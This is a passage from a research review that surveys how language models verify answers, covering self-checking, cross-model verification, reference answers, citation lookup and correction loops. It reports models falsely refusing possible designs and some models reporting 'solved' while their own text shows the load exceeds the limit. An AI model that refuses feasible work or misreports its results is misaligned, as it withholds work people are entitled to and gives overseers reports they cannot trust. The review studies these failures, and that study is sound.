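The samples are small, so the confidence intervals are wide. The study uses the Wilson method, which gives a 95% interval of 84–100% for 20 rejections out of 20 and 1–24% for one out of 20. A result of 10 out of 20 would give 30–70%. A model that rejected none of 38 possible designs could still have a false rejection rate as high as 9%. The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on beams is far too large to be due to chance, but the samples are too small to rank the top models.

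An additional set of problems narrowed the confidence intervals for some models. Across both sets, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, including some only 0.01% beyond the limit, and none of the 70 possible ones. This puts their false-acceptance and false-rejection rates below about 5% on this kind of problem.

#### What "calculation and rejection diverge" means

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could calculate the limits, each with a median error of at most 0.014% on separate questions that asked only for the limit. They still accepted beams with loads 10–30% beyond collapse. Of the 74 accepted replies from these models, 27 reported "solved" even though their text stated that the load or speed exceeded the limit, or gave a limit below that load or speed.

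Part of the problem was that the beam questions did not specify which of two sections controls the strength at the middle support. Choosing the stronger one makes most of the impossible beams possible. But Opus 5 also accepted five of the six beams that were impossible under either reading. When Yang and Wang added the missing rule and declared the numbers exact, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 original impossible beams.

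Asking a narrower question worked much better. The researchers gave the models new designs with clear assumptions and asked only whether each structure could reach the stated load or speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 of its impossible beams, and neither rejected a possible design. When asked for a full answer on the same designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40 impossible ones.

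The false rejection rate also depended on how the question was asked. When GPT-6-Luna had to give a full answer, it rejected between 10 and 13 of the 20 possible disks, depending on the format and the information supplied. When asked only whether a disk was feasible, it rejected none of the possible disks and 14 of the 20 impossible ones. Its false rejections in full answers therefore had little to do with its ability to recognise a possible design.

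Changing the instructions for refusal had less consistent effects. On the original beams, clearer wording raised Opus 5's rejections from 3 to 10 out of 20, and letting it mark each quantity separately raised them to 14, with no refusals of possible beams. The advantage of separate marks was not consistent on new problems.

The researchers also tried a scoring rule that gave one point for a correct answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for "cannot solve". Under this rule, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, and still accepted every possible one. But the rule made Claude Haiku 5.5 refuse 16 of the 20 possible beams.

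## Experiments in which models check their own answers

The easiest verifier to obtain is the model that wrote the answer, and early papers reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. Two later papers cast doubt on this. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested two rounds of self-correction on GSM8K and two question-answering benchmarks. Without outside feedback, the models often changed right answers to wrong ones.

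Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, traced the damage from self-checking to false rejection. They tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 of each. In Game of 24, it had to write an arithmetic expression that equals 24, and in graph colouring, it had to give linked nodes different colours. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to restack some blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld was the same task with the names disguised. GPT-4 proposed a solution and judged it in a separate query. If it found a fault, it tried again with its past attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

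| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Accuracy when GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Accuracy with an exact checker and 15 fresh attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| GPT-4's false rejection rate | 20.7% | 95.8% | 15.5% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4's false acceptance rate | 10.4% | 6.5% | 18.6% | 0.5% |

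On graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4% of the correct solutions and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts were useless for telling them apart. The loop discarded nearly every correct colouring and ended with a later, usually worse one. GPT-4's overall accuracy as a judge was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting everything. Self-checking helped on Blocksworld, where false rejection was much rarer. The drop on Game of 24 was only two problems and could easily be chance.

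Newer results look quite different. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge their own first answers to 540 problems in mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 57% | 23% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 23% | 41% | 0.36 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 9% | 58% | 0.33 |
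| Qwen2.5, 7B | 5% | 85% | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 3% | 79% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 5% | 57% | 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | 11% | 15% | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | 8% | 12% | 0.80 |

Six of the eight models rejected at most 11% of their correct answers, but four of those six accepted more than half of their wrong ones. Only the GPT-OSS models did well on both measures. The table shows that false rejection is no longer the usual problem when a model checks itself. It doesn't prove that a modern model would do better at graph colouring, because the tasks are not the ones GPT-4 failed.

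### The study of 37 models

Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checking by other models. They used 37 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some are base models, which have only been pre-trained, and the rest are post-trained, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions or to reason.

Three of the nine benchmarks are synthetic: Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, which asks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. The other six are GSM8K, AIME, the science and social science parts of MMLU, the commonsense test CSQA and the graduate-level science test GPQA. Each verifier reasoned about a solver's response and then marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers averaged the results separately for verifiers checking their own responses, those of other solvers in the same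 family and those of solvers in other families.

They first checked whether verifier gain predicts the result of real resampling. Using the three smallest post-trained models from each line, they ran all 144 pairs of solver and verifier. The solver tried each problem until the verifier accepted an answer. If the verifier rejected ten answers, the last one counted. Predicted and actual gain correlated much more strongly with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since the measure assumes unlimited attempts. This supports using verifier gain to rank pairs of models, but it is weaker evidence for the exact size of a gain, especially for large models, which they did not test.

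#### Size and the solver's identity

Among the 21 post-trained models, false rejection fell consistently as verifiers got larger, while false acceptance was erratic and often rose. The table from Samanta and colleagues shows the same trade-off for the Llama models but not for the Qwen2.5 models.

In self-verification, larger models may accept more wrong answers because the solver grows along with the verifier, and stronger solvers' mistakes are harder to spot. This can't easily explain why Lu and colleagues also saw larger verifiers accept more wrong answers within the DeepSeek family. There, the largest model judged only solvers smaller than itself and the smallest judged only larger ones, so the largest should have had the easier job.

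Verifiers that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly fewer from models in other families. Cross-family verification gave the largest gains and self-verification the smallest. More accurate solvers didn't gain more from self-verification.

Part of this is because an accurate solver leaves little room for improvement. But that doesn't explain the rise in false acceptance, which one would expect if a model tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes.

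#### Similar solutions and shared mistakes

To test this more directly, Lu and colleagues turned each solution into a vector with a text-embedding model and measured how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their solutions were more similar to the solver's. Across model families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear pattern.

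Lu and colleagues describe this as a bias towards familiar reasoning. But if verifiers solve the problem themselves and compare answers, mistakes they share with the solver would produce the same correlation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Both are reasons to use a verifier whose solutions differ from the solver's.

Models from different families can still be closely related. The study's DeepSeek models are Qwen models retrained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, yet the study counts them as a separate family from Qwen2.5. It also treats the base and post-trained versions of one model as different families. Measured similarity is probably a better guide than the family name.

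#### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME had the highest verification accuracy relative to solving accuracy, and the highest gains. This makes sense for Sudoku and 3SAT, because finding a solution can require a search, while checking one only requires going through the rules. The general theory is of little use for instances this small, with 12 empty cells in Sudoku or at most eight variables in 3SAT, but checking a solution still avoids the search.

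Matrix multiplication offers no such shortcut in the form tested, and the gains were smaller. The same is true of MMLU, CSQA and GPQA, where a model that lacks a fact needed to answer a question also lacks it when checking the answer. AIME is a less certain case because its problems go back to 1983, and Lu and colleagues suspect that some models were trained on similar problems.

Verification was more accurate on tasks that solvers found easy, and checks by other models produced larger gains on those tasks. But the gains from self-verification were essentially unrelated to task difficulty.

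### Why reasoning models gain little from a second check

Post-training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When models checked their own answers, post-training lowered the false rejection rate but raised false acceptance and reduced the verifier gain. When they checked answers from other model families, it increased the gain, most of all for Qwen3.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already checked their work by the time they answer. They searched solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the two families that still gained something from self-verification.

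A model's check can improve its answers during solving yet show no gain when the model is asked to check them again. Suppose 60% of a model's drafts are correct, and its check accepts 90% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones. If the model keeps drafting until one passes, about 82% of its final answers are correct. If it is then asked to check those answers and repeats its earlier verdicts, it accepts all of them. Its measured false rejection rate is zero, its false acceptance rate is 100% and its verifier gain is zero, although the first check raised accuracy from 60% to 82%. A second check with the same error rates but independent errors would have raised accuracy to 93%.

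The evidence for this account is only suggestive, because it compares four model families that differ in many other ways, and the presence of a keyword doesn't show that a check changed anything. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite analyses that found most such checks to be "fake verification", with little effect on the final answer. If so, the low gains must have another cause, such as a model making the same mistake when it solves and when it checks. Running one model with and without its spontaneous checking would be a better test.

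### Does the gap grow with training?

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that self-verification becomes more useful as models get more training compute. They define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after it filters them by its own verdicts, minus the accuracy before filtering. This measure is similar to verifier gain.

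Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in GSM8K and MATH and scored each answer once. Very small models, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2, gained nothing with nearly every scoring method. The relative gap is the gain on each problem divided by the largest gain possible on that problem. When larger models reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10, this gap rose steadily with pre-training compute.

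Dividing the gain by the initial error rate can change which model appears to benefit more. Suppose that filtering raises one model's accuracy from 50% to 60% and a stronger model's from 90% to 94%, with all problems equally hard. The relative gap doubles, from 20% to 40%, while the absolute gain falls from 10 points to 4. Song and colleagues found no comparable trend in the absolute gap, and Lu and colleagues measured absolute gains, so to that extent the two studies don't conflict.

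The two studies also tested different kinds of models. Song and colleagues used base models to avoid the effects of post-training, while Lu and colleagues found negligible self-verification gains in post-trained reasoning models. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with the verifier's capability and shrank with the generator's, and Zhou and colleagues later found much the same in their grid study. When a model checks its own answers, greater capability improves both the verifier and the generator, so the result depends on which effect is larger. More pre-training may improve checking enough to catch a growing share of the remaining errors. Reasoning training may then teach the model to do much of that checking while solving the problem, so a second pass can't add the same benefit again.

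The studies also filtered answers differently. Song and colleagues used scores, so they could keep only a model's highest-rated answers, while Lu and colleagues used a single yes/no verdict, which can hide a useful signal when the verifier is lenient.

#### A gap that opens and closes

A more controlled experiment suggests that the gap needn't move in one direction, at least for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The training data contained only statements of the facts. At each stage, the researchers asked the models to produce the missing answer, to confirm the correct one and to reject a false one.

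Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could produce them. More training usually closed this gap, but it persisted throughout in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original answers fell sharply, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real data from 2002 to 2024. The gap opened for older events and closed for more recent ones when the data were stock index prices or basketball scores, which are widely covered. It never fully closed for lottery numbers, which few people write about.

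This result is compatible with the low gains on factual benchmarks in the 37-model study, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, including the correct one. A model choosing among its own answers can't select a correct one it never produced, even if it would recognise it. The result is also about recall, so it doesn't show that the gap in mathematics appears and disappears for the same reason.

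The experiment showed that further training can create one kind of false acceptance. After the researchers replaced a fact with an updated version, the models gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed the old one. Nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer was now wrong.

### A mathematical model of self-improvement

If a model is better at judging answers than at producing them, training it on the answers it selects should improve its answers until that advantage disappears. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a pair of equations in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*.

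They measure capability by uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a response, so lower is better. Let S be the average uncertainty of ordinary responses and V the average for responses selected with the help of the model's own scores. The gap is G = S − V, and during training

dS/dt = −α(kG − b)

dV/dt = −β(kG − b)

The constants α and β set how fast the solver and verifier improve, with α larger, while k and b describe how strongly the gap drives improvement. Subtracting the equations gives

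dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b)

so the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and both capabilities level off along with it. For example, suppose that S starts at 100 and V at 80, that α is twice β and that b is zero. While the gap closes from 20 to 0, the solver's uncertainty falls by 40 and the verifier's by 20, and both end at 60.

Over ten rounds of self-training, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Its accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. Song and colleagues had also seen the gap fall to roughly zero within a few rounds, while the answers became less diverse.

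The curves are weaker evidence about verification than they seem. Sun and colleagues discard responses with low scores, then select the remaining one with the lowest uncertainty per token. Selected responses will therefore tend to have lower uncertainty than ordinary ones even if the scores are useless. Training on them should then make the model more confident, whether or not the responses are correct. Accuracy did rise, so the procedure worked, but the equations don't describe accuracy directly.

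Taken literally, the equations also imply, oddly, that a worse solver with the same verifier ends up better, because a larger gap produces more improvement and nothing in the equations limits it. If S starts at 120 in the example instead of 100, it ends at 40 instead of 60. Sun and colleagues present a larger initial gap as an advantage, but this can hold only if the constants stay the same, and a much weaker solver would probably have different ones.

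They estimated α for versions of one small model at different training stages, and it was 146.3 after pre-training and basic fine-tuning and 16.0 after the full course of post-training. The fully trained version had much less to gain from its own verdicts, which is consistent with the 37-model study. Adding answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, raised final accuracy on MATH by 1.2 to 3.4 points on average but made little difference on GSM8K.

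### Self-checking inside a correction loop

Samanta and colleagues then used self-verification in a loop. A model writes a solution one step at a time and then judges it. If it rejects the solution, it picks out the first faulty step, returns to the step before it and continues from there.

When an outside check told the models which solutions were wrong, the loop raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points. When the models relied on their own verdicts, the average gain was 3.3 points. Evidently the models could find and repair errors, and were limited mainly by their judgments of which solutions were wrong.

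In later rounds, the models also accepted a far smaller share of correct answers, although they flagged a growing share of the wrong answers still in the loop. Overall accuracy stayed between 70% and 87% and did not reflect this decline.

Selection could explain much of the collapse. Suppose a model rejects 2% of correct answers on nine-tenths of the problems and 80% on the remaining tenth, so its false rejection rate is about 10% in the first round. If it produces another correct answer to every problem still in the loop, the rate in the second round is about 66%. The rate rises without any change in the model because most of the problems on which it usually accepts correct answers have left the loop. Limiting the number of rounds would avoid some of the damage, as would returning to the first answer when no later one passes.

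Over all rounds, the loop corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of initially correct ones wrong. At the same rates, a solver that was right more than about 73% of the time at the start would lose more correct answers than it gained.

#### Feedback and the GPT-OSS models

Samanta and colleagues then had each model check its solution by writing questions about it and answering them without the solution in view. Averaged over all models, this caught 59% of wrong answers, compared with 55% for the earlier method, with no change in false rejection. They also passed the model's criticisms on to the next attempt. With both changes, accuracy rose by 22.2 points for the larger GPT-OSS model and 15.9 for the smaller one, but by no more than 3.9 points for any other model.

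These gains seem to conflict with the finding that reasoning models get little from checking themselves. But GPT-OSS normally reasons in a separate section before it answers, and Samanta and colleagues left that section empty so that all of the model's reasoning would be visible. This may have prevented much of the checking that the model would otherwise have done while solving the problems. If so, the loop partly restored an ability that the setup had removed, and the result supports Lu and colleagues' account.

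#### What happened at 8 and 70 billion parameters

In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to write a solution, judge it and try again if they rejected it, all within one response. Training rewarded both correct solutions and correct verdicts. The table covers first attempts on the 500 problems in MATH500. J, precision and gain are calculated from the reported counts.

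| | Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.1, 70B | Llama 3.3, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver accuracy | 59.0% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| False rejection rate | 9.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| False acceptance rate | 34.1% | 87.0% | 78.4% |
| Overall accuracy of verdicts | 80.2% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| J | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Precision | 79.2% | 79.4% | 81.6% |
| Verifier gain | 20.2 points | 2.4 points | 3.8 points |

The verdicts are about equally accurate overall in all three columns, but the verifiers behave very differently. Llama 3.1 70B accepted all 385 of its correct answers and 100 of its 115 wrong ones. The 8B model rejected 29 of its correct answers but caught about two-thirds of its wrong ones.

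There are other possible reasons besides size. Each model judged its own answers, and the 70B models' mistakes were probably harder to spot. The reward may also have mattered. A solver that is right 77% of the time gets 77% of the reward for verdicts by accepting everything, so the reward does little to teach it to reject answers. The 8B model, by contrast, solved only one of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and rejected all 30 of its answers, including the correct one, for a verdict accuracy of 97%.

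Even the 8B model's better verdicts improved accuracy only modestly. On MATH500, its second attempts corrected 18 wrong answers but made 8 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 59.0% to 61.0%. The original model scored 52.2%, so most of the improvement over it was already present in the first attempts.

### Training models to check themselves

Chen and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained one copy of each to solve mathematics problems. They trained another copy only to judge its own solutions, using reference answers to label them. They used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers in this training to avoid rewarding a model for accepting everything. Both copies then judged solutions by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

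| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Verdict accuracy after training to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Verdict accuracy after training to verify | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| Solving accuracy after training to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Solving accuracy after training to verify | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Average solution length after training to solve, in tokens | 1,604 | 3,273 | 4,458 |
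| Average solution length after training to verify, in tokens | 1,227 | 1,936 | 1,152 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to verify improves both verification and solving, while learning to solve doesn't improve verification. The results for the two smaller models fit this conclusion well. For the 7B model, however, training to solve raised verdict accuracy by 4.4 points and training to verify raised it by 5.0, so the difference had almost disappeared. It is unknown whether it would return in larger models.

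The solving results are more surprising. The copies trained to verify matched the copies trained to solve, with much shorter solutions, even though they were never rewarded for solving a problem. For the smallest model, matching took little improvement, because training to solve raised its majority-vote accuracy on MATH500 only from 52.2% to 54.2%. Training to verify raised it to 55.2%.

Self-verification also became more useful for choosing among answers. Before the 1.5B model was trained to verify, adding its verdicts to a majority vote lowered accuracy on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, by 3.6 points. After training, its verdicts had no effect on Minerva and raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three other benchmarks. The largest gain, on AIME 2025, amounts to one problem.

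Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 1.5B and 7B models their best average solving accuracy, 22.7% and 40.3%, and brought the 3B model within 0.1 points of its best. Chen and colleagues report only the overall accuracy of the verdicts, so their results can't show whether the trained models reject fewer correct answers or just catch more wrong ones.

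## Experiments that give the verifier a reference answer, a source or a test to run

A model that checks its own work often overlooks mistakes it made the first time. Outside information could help a verifier reject wrong answers it would have accepted, or accept correct answers it would have rejected. A correct reference answer tends to help with both. Sources and databases mostly help the verifier catch errors, and some ways of using them make it reject more correct answers.

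### Reference answers from experts

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a verifier on questions that need specialist knowledge. Financial professionals wrote 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions, with a full worked answer to each question. One conversation asks how an accounting standard treats short leases and then how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models from 2024 answered all 200 questions, and three annotators graded each of the 1,200 responses, marking a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The study left out the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

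Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the expert's answer. The table shows their agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: expert's | Could not: no reference | Could not: own | Could not: expert's |
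|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5, 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them the expert's answer fixed most of this problem. It also helped, but less, on questions they could answer.

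Comparisons within one half of the table are more reliable than comparisons between the halves, because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong responses. With an expert reference, GPT-4o seems to do better by kappa on the questions it couldn't answer (0.81 against 0.59), but its F1 score, another measure of agreement, was about the same in both groups (0.84 and 0.86).

Over all the responses, the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had a kappa of 0.63 when given expert references, while the stronger judge, GPT-4o, had 0.47 without them. Giving both models the references narrowed the gap between them from 0.23 to 0.05. A newer model could probably answer more of these questions and would then gain less from a reference, but it should still need one on questions that are too hard for it.

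The judge's own answer was a much worse grounding signal. It helped some judges a little on questions they could answer, but no judge had a kappa above 0.23 with it on questions they couldn't. Phi-4's overall kappa rose from 0.27 to 0.47 when it used its own answer, even though it didn't improve on either group of questions. It may just have rejected more responses to hard questions, where most responses were wrong anyway.

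Giving the judges an expert reference lowered their average false rejection and false acceptance rates. It also reduced their tendency to be more lenient towards their own responses.

### Wrong, incomplete and unsuitable references

A reference helps only if it is right. Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the expert answers so that they looked similar but reached a wrong conclusion. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited ones. The edited references made false acceptance rare but raised false rejection, because the judges compared correct responses with a wrong answer. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not lower kappa (0.50). References written by GPT-4o and checked by people scored 0.61, so a model can write the reference as long as a person checks it.

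Wrong references also occur in real benchmarks. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those references had a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning. A judge that follows a wrong reference rejects the correct answer, so if 10% of a benchmark's references are wrong, even a perfect matcher falsely rejects about 10% of correct answers, assuming correct answers are spread evenly over the questions. Some judges noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it, but most verdicts that went against an edited reference were reasoning errors.

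Even with good references, a judge may be too strict about missing detail. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a language-model judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that have an official answer. The raters accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge 62.1%. The published counts give a false rejection rate of 15% and a false acceptance rate of 3%. Some rejected answers agreed with the facts but were less specific than the judge required.

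A correct reference can also mislead the judge when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues asked judges to find errors in summaries of news articles. A judge that saw a correct reference summary but not the article had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it had with neither. Showing the judge the article raised its precision, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain. Two good summaries can include different facts, so a judge that treats differences from the reference as errors will reject good summaries.

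### Small models trained to match answers

When a question has one definite answer, much of reference-based verification is comparison, which small models can learn. For *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to find the final answer in a long response and compare it with the reference. The training set had 43,204 examples based on responses from 15 models. To cover formatting differences that cause errors in rule-based checkers, they rewrote mathematical answers in equivalent forms, replaced option letters with numerals and varied phrases such as "The answer is B".

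All the trained models had an accuracy and F1 above 95% on two test sets in which people had checked every label. One of the sets came from seven benchmarks absent from the training data. The smallest model did better than every other method in the comparison except GPT-4o, and a 3-billion-parameter version also beat GPT-4o. Model size seems to matter much less for matching answers to a reference than for judging them without one, probably because a verifier with a reference doesn't have to solve the problem.

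A verifier with 95% accuracy can still reject a fair number of correct answers. If 60% of the answers are correct and every mistake is a false rejection, it rejects about 8% of the correct ones. The results also cover only multiple choice, mathematics, short answers and classification, where a reference is most likely to be enough to decide whether an answer is correct.

### Source documents and stated requirements

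For text that should follow from a document, the natural grounding signal is the document. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims labelled by whether a source supports them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy rose from between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source (a J of at most 0.17) to between 0.775 and 0.795 with it (a J of at least 0.55), so even the weakest judge with the source did far better than the strongest without it.

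Another experiment varied four inputs separately and found that they affect different errors. Showing the judge the source raised the share of real defects it found by 32 percentage points and accounted for the whole gain in detection. Stating the requirements for a good answer reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. (The judge lists every fault it thinks it has found, so one answer can produce several false alarms.) Showing the user's question improved neither detection nor the false-alarm rate. A developer who supplies only the source may therefore catch many more errors but still reject many correct answers.

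Giving the judge a plausible but unrelated text of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, presumably because the judge found no support in it for true statements. The most relevant 11% of the correct source preserved 98% of the detection rate. Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88.

### Looking up citations

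The result of a database search is harder to interpret than a supplied document, because a search can fail even when the record exists. The citation benchmark *HALLMARK*, which shows how much this matters, contains 1,036 genuine entries and 1,490 false ones. Nearly all the genuine entries are database records of papers from major machine-learning conferences. Some false entries are genuine ones with altered details, others were invented by language models or people, and 108 are fabrications found in real papers.

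The table gives results for the public development set of 1,119 entries. The paper's "false positive rate" is the share of valid entries flagged as fabricated, which is the false rejection rate in this report. Bibtex-updater is a rule-based program that compares entries with bibliographic databases.

| Verifier | Valid entries flagged | False entries flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 5.0% | 47.6% | 0.43 |
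| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 15.4% | 90.6% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 41.1% | 83.7% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 70.2% | 91.1% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 with optional database searches | 47.8% | 96.7% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 with optional use of bibtex-updater | 47.0% | 98.0% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.1, always shown bibtex-updater's output | 14.4% | 84.3% | 0.70 |
| Bibtex-updater alone | 5.1% | 82.0% | 0.77 |
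| Bibtex-updater, then GPT-5.1 for uncertain entries | 3.9% | 97.4% | 0.94 |

Letting GPT-5.1 search the databases helped it catch more false entries, but it also flagged more of the genuine ones. The model could make up to five searches per entry and tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found nothing, so each extra search added another chance of rejecting a genuine entry. If each search independently missed a genuine record 10% of the time, a model that always followed this rule would wrongly flag 41% of genuine entries within five searches.

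GPT-5.1 rejected 47.0% of valid entries when it could choose whether to run bibtex-updater, but 14.4% when it always saw the program's output. The difference was smaller on a second test set, where the rates were about 36% and 26%.

The best results came from letting the program decide most cases and sending only the uncertain ones to the language model. On the second test set, this arrangement flagged about 6% of valid entries. Because the researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, they treat its results as an upper bound on what such a system could achieve.

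When fabricated citations are rare, even a verifier with a low false rejection rate flags mostly genuine ones, so a person still has to review the flags. If one entry in 100 is fabricated, only about 6% of the entries that Claude Opus 4.7 flags are fabricated, compared with about 20% for the combined system.

Checkers sometimes disagree because they define fabrication differently. If an entry describes a real paper but gives the wrong conference, one checker may call it fabricated and another a careless mistake. Relabeling these cases changes which verifier ranks first.

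### What a false flag costs in a correction loop

A false flag wastes someone's time in *HALLMARK*, but in an automatic correction loop it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) studied this with four models and more than 500 questions about chemicals and materials. An ordinary program extracted claims such as a molecular formula and compared them with databases. If a claim didn't match, the program gave the model the database value and prompted it to correct the answer.

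Among answers in which the model committed to a formula, the loop reduced the error rate from 22% to 4%. The researchers express the error rate after correction as

e₁ = e₀ × (1 − d × r) + (1 − e₀) × f × b

Here e₀ is the original error rate, d is the share of wrong claims that the program flags, and r is the share of those that the model repairs. The false rejection rate is f, and b is the chance that rewriting a falsely flagged claim makes it wrong. The first part counts errors that remain, and the second counts correct answers that the loop makes wrong.

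For molecular formulas, e₀ was 22%, d was 82% and r was 97%. The first part of the formula gives 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. Across kinds of claim, models repaired 80–97% of the errors that the program flagged, but the share flagged ranged from 19% to 94%. Detection was therefore the main limit on how much the loop could help.

Some errors went undetected for trivial reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, and the loop corrected almost none of them because the model wrote subscripts in characters that the program couldn't read. Unreadable answers passed unchecked here, but many mathematics graders would reject them, so the same parsing problem can cause either false acceptance or false rejection, depending on how the system treats unreadable answers by default.

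The formula also shows why false rejection matters more for strong models. Suppose a model gets 1% of answers wrong, the checker rejects 10% of the correct ones, and a fifth of the resulting rewrites are wrong. The loop then adds errors to about 2% of the answers, while perfect detection and repair could remove errors from only 1%. Polat and colleagues observed a small net loss of this kind when the most capable models answered questions about physical constants, where they already made few mistakes.

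Many false flags occurred because the models and the database used different conventions. The program flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity, and 107 of them were correct. The models had given measured values, while the database contained calculated values, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts too low. If the loop had acted on these flags, it would have replaced correct measurements with less accurate values.

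Polat and colleagues also tried flagging answers that varied across eight samples from the same model. For one property, formation energy, this raised detection from 19% to about 94%, but final accuracy stayed the same or got slightly worse. With Claude Sonnet 5, the method flagged 94% of all answers and 94% of the correct ones, so a flag gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct. The flags also didn't include a database value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the model rewrote them.

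Kumar and colleagues found a similar effect when a judge's feedback guided revisions. Their judge saw a model's answers but not the instructions the answers had to follow. After revision, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%.

### Tests that the model writes itself

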